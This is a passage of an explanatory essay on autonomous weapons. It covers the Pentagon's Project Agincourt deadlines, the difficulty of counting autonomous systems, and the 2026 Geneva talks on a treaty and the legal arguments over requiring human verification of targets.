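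A memo of the same day created Project Agincourt to prepare the command by 1 October 2027. Hegseth named the project after the battle of 1415, in which English longbows beat a larger French army in expensive armour. France won the war, as Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, points out. Owen West, who was running the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, leads the project with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who had developed uncrewed systems. On 30 November they set these deadlines:

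| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services to create robotics careers |
| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress about the command's proposed powers, including the power to buy weapons |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate the first permanent commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Bring the command to a first working state |

Sources disagree about how much of this requires action by Congress. Vincent writes that a new combatant command must be authorised by law. The National Law Review says that the president can create one under an existing statute if he notifies Congress within 60 days, as Trump did when he re-established Space Command in 2019. The second account is more convincing about the headquarters, since it cites a statute and a precedent. But the Senate would have to confirm the four-star commander, and the command may need new legislation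 before it can control its own budget and buy weapons in the way Hegseth described. The November memo says that if Congress doesn't act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

The Senate Armed Services Committee already supports something similar. Its defence bill for fiscal 2027 would authorise a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line, career paths and authority to run operational tests, though with less power to buy weapons. Only the Senate's bill contained the provision. Until Congress approves a separate budget, most of the money will stay with the Army, Navy and Air Force, and the project's staff will mainly advise on how to spend it. Without waiting for Congress, the Army's acting secretary ordered new autonomous units on 1 October and asked for systems including combat vehicles and "autonomous fires" to be delivered sooner, by fiscal 2028.

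The memo describes the command's mission as building uncrewed systems at scale and "winning the cost exchange", with no mention of reaction time or jamming. Winning the cost exchange means spending less to destroy an enemy's weapons than the enemy spent on them. To take invented prices, a defender who shoots down a $40,000 drone with a $2 million missile spends $50 for every dollar the attacker spent. Cheap remotely piloted drones would improve that ratio too, so cost alone is a reason to buy drones but not a reason to let them choose targets. Cost leads to autonomy indirectly, once a force has more drones than its pilots or radio channels can handle.

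West and Strasiser promised in a letter of 19 October that competitions, exercises and combat performance would decide which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity, MeriTalk reports. This is a better test than a manufacturer's demonstration, but judges who count only destroyed targets will favour software that attacks readily. The exercises would also need to include friendly and civilian vehicles, for the same reason as tests of Patriot.

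### Is the number of autonomous weapons growing?

According to Bajak, scientists, industry experts and Pentagon officials largely agreed in 2023 that the United States would have fully autonomous lethal weapons within a few years. But the Pentagon had owned autonomous weapons, by its own definition, since Phalanx entered service in 1980, so any claim about a trend depends on which weapons are counted as autonomous.

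The best-known count of weapon systems with autonomous functions is in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), by Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The report covers 381 weapons and military robots, based on public information. Of the systems already in service, 49 could find and attack targets without a person's intervention. Many of these were missile defences such as Phalanx.

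A single survey of existing weapons can't show a trend, because it leaves out those that armed forces had already scrapped. The German and American homing torpedoes of 1943 would be missing, for example. Sorting the surveyed systems by the year they entered service would therefore make the early decades look emptier than they were and would seem to show steady growth.

Such counts also list types, not individual weapons. Suppose a survey lists 50 types of autonomous weapon in one year and 60 a decade later, a rise of 20%. If armed forces own an average of 200 weapons of each type in the first year and 5,000 in the second, the number of weapons has grown from 10,000 to 300,000, or thirtyfold. These numbers are made up, but drone production in Ukraine has jumped in this way. Researchers would also struggle to classify software that a company sells to many drone makers, a drone that becomes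 autonomous when its operator changes a setting, or anything secret. And a survey would record what a weapon can do, but not how often crews use its automatic mode.

Project counts, by contrast, include too much. In 2023 the Pentagon had more than 800 unclassified AI-related projects, but many were still in testing and typically helped people analyse information. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former Navy pilot, told the Associated Press that there was "no AI running around on its own".

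There is strong evidence that militaries have long been automating more individual tasks, from SAGE's tracking of bombers to terminal guidance and Maven's target lists. More weapons probably choose their own targets now than in 2017, given what investigators found in Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia. But nobody has published a count, which would have to include weapons whose owners deny that they work this way.

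### What China says

Hicks presented Replicator as an answer to China, and Chinese writing lends her some support. China's 2019 defence white paper says that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", meaning war that relies heavily on AI. Elsa Kania, an American specialist who reads Chinese military texts, reported in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that some Chinese strategists expected combat to become too fast for human minds to follow, much as Adams had predicted in America. Yet in 2018 China told the UN talks that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. The ban would cover very little, because China's definition included only weapons that, among other conditions, were impossible to stop once activated and could learn beyond what their makers intended. Few commanders would want such a weapon. Strategists' articles are weak evidence of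 what China has built, but they do show that officers in both countries expect speed to force people out of decisions, and either side can cite the other as the reason to automate first.

### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can block a new rule. The 2021 review conference returned the subject to a group of experts because of resistance from Russia, the United States and others, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*.

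The experts had a draft by September 2026. On the last day of that session, the American and Russian delegations pressed for changes for about 15 hours behind closed doors. Each had around ten lawyers, about double the number in many other delegations, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the amendments, Adevărul reports. According to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, the final draft no longer included the requirement that weapons work "predictably" and "reliably", a clause on ethics, or a requirement that a person verify targets identified by AI before an attack. Both articles rely on the Washington Post, whose account of the closed meeting must come from people who were there. Neither government commented. The experts had still agreed on the elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether it would be legally binding, according to Anews'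 *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

The review conference of November 2026 had to decide what to do with those elements. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

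The delegates reached a compromise early on 21 November. Some had objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference chose "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts now have two years to write an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, Anews reports. The UN secretary-general had wanted such a treaty finished by the end of 2026.

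The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". It pointed out that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier. That is more states than belong to the convention, but the committee votes by majority and can't oblige anyone to negotiate. After the failure in 2021, campaigners suggested that willing states could write a treaty elsewhere and put pressure on the rest, as had happened with anti-personnel mines. The mine ban changed the behaviour of many armies, although the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

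### Would existing law be enough?

Nobody at the Geneva talks disputes that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. Those laws require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take feasible precautions. Supporters of new limits argue that these duties depend on the attacker knowing roughly what an attack will hit. A person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. If a commander sends a drone to spend an hour searching a town for military trucks to attack, nobody can weigh the risk to bystanders beside a truck that the drone hasn't found yet.

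The Red Cross wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. The UN human rights office says that it may be hard to hold anyone accountable for what such a weapon does, and that unless states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, armed groups and criminals could get hold of them.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) is also most persuasive on accountability. Ramos led an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. After twenty hours of fighting, his radio intercepts, snipers and machine-gun team all seemed to confirm that the enemy was closing in. He authorised them to fire at what turned out to be the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. He thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the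 reports but should not make such decisions in close combat, where a figure in a window might be holding a rifle or hanging out laundry.

His story shows what is lost when no person makes the decision, even though it is an awkward argument for human judgment, which had just failed despite having every advantage. Ramos also accepts that autonomous weapons may work in simpler surroundings such as high altitude or the open ocean, although the Vincennes and Gettysburg incidents show that the sky over the sea can be crowded too.

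The American government has preferred guidance without legal force. In 2021 its delegation said a non-binding text would help to clarify what international law requires and encourage responsible behaviour. The United States also wrote a voluntary declaration on military AI, which China, Russia, Iran, India and Pakistan had not signed by late 2023. The case for this approach is that the law already forbids using a weapon that can't be aimed at a military target, so a new ban would either repeat the rule or prohibit weapons that might make fewer mistakes than tired soldiers. A treaty could also constrain countries that obey it while others cheat, and outsiders would struggle to detect a violation hidden in software.

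The point about cheating is serious, but the claim that existing law is sufficient is weaker. In September, the United States and Russia insisted on removing a requirement that a person verify targets identified by AI. If the law already required this, they would have lost nothing by keeping it in the text. Their insistence suggests that they think the law allows them to skip that step, at least sometimes, and the treaty's supporters want to close this gap.

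The two sides may be closer on missile defence than their dispute suggests. A gun that fires only at incoming missiles doesn't target people, and the Red Cross's outline would restrict such weapons without banning them. Directive 3000.09 draws a similar line, since its exemption for supervised defences has never covered weapons that select people as targets. A duty to verify targets would matter much more for drones under jamming. If a pilot marks a truck before losing the picture, the target has been verified, so terminal guidance would probably still be allowed. A drone that searches for a truck after losing its link could not meet the requirement, because nobody could see what it had found.
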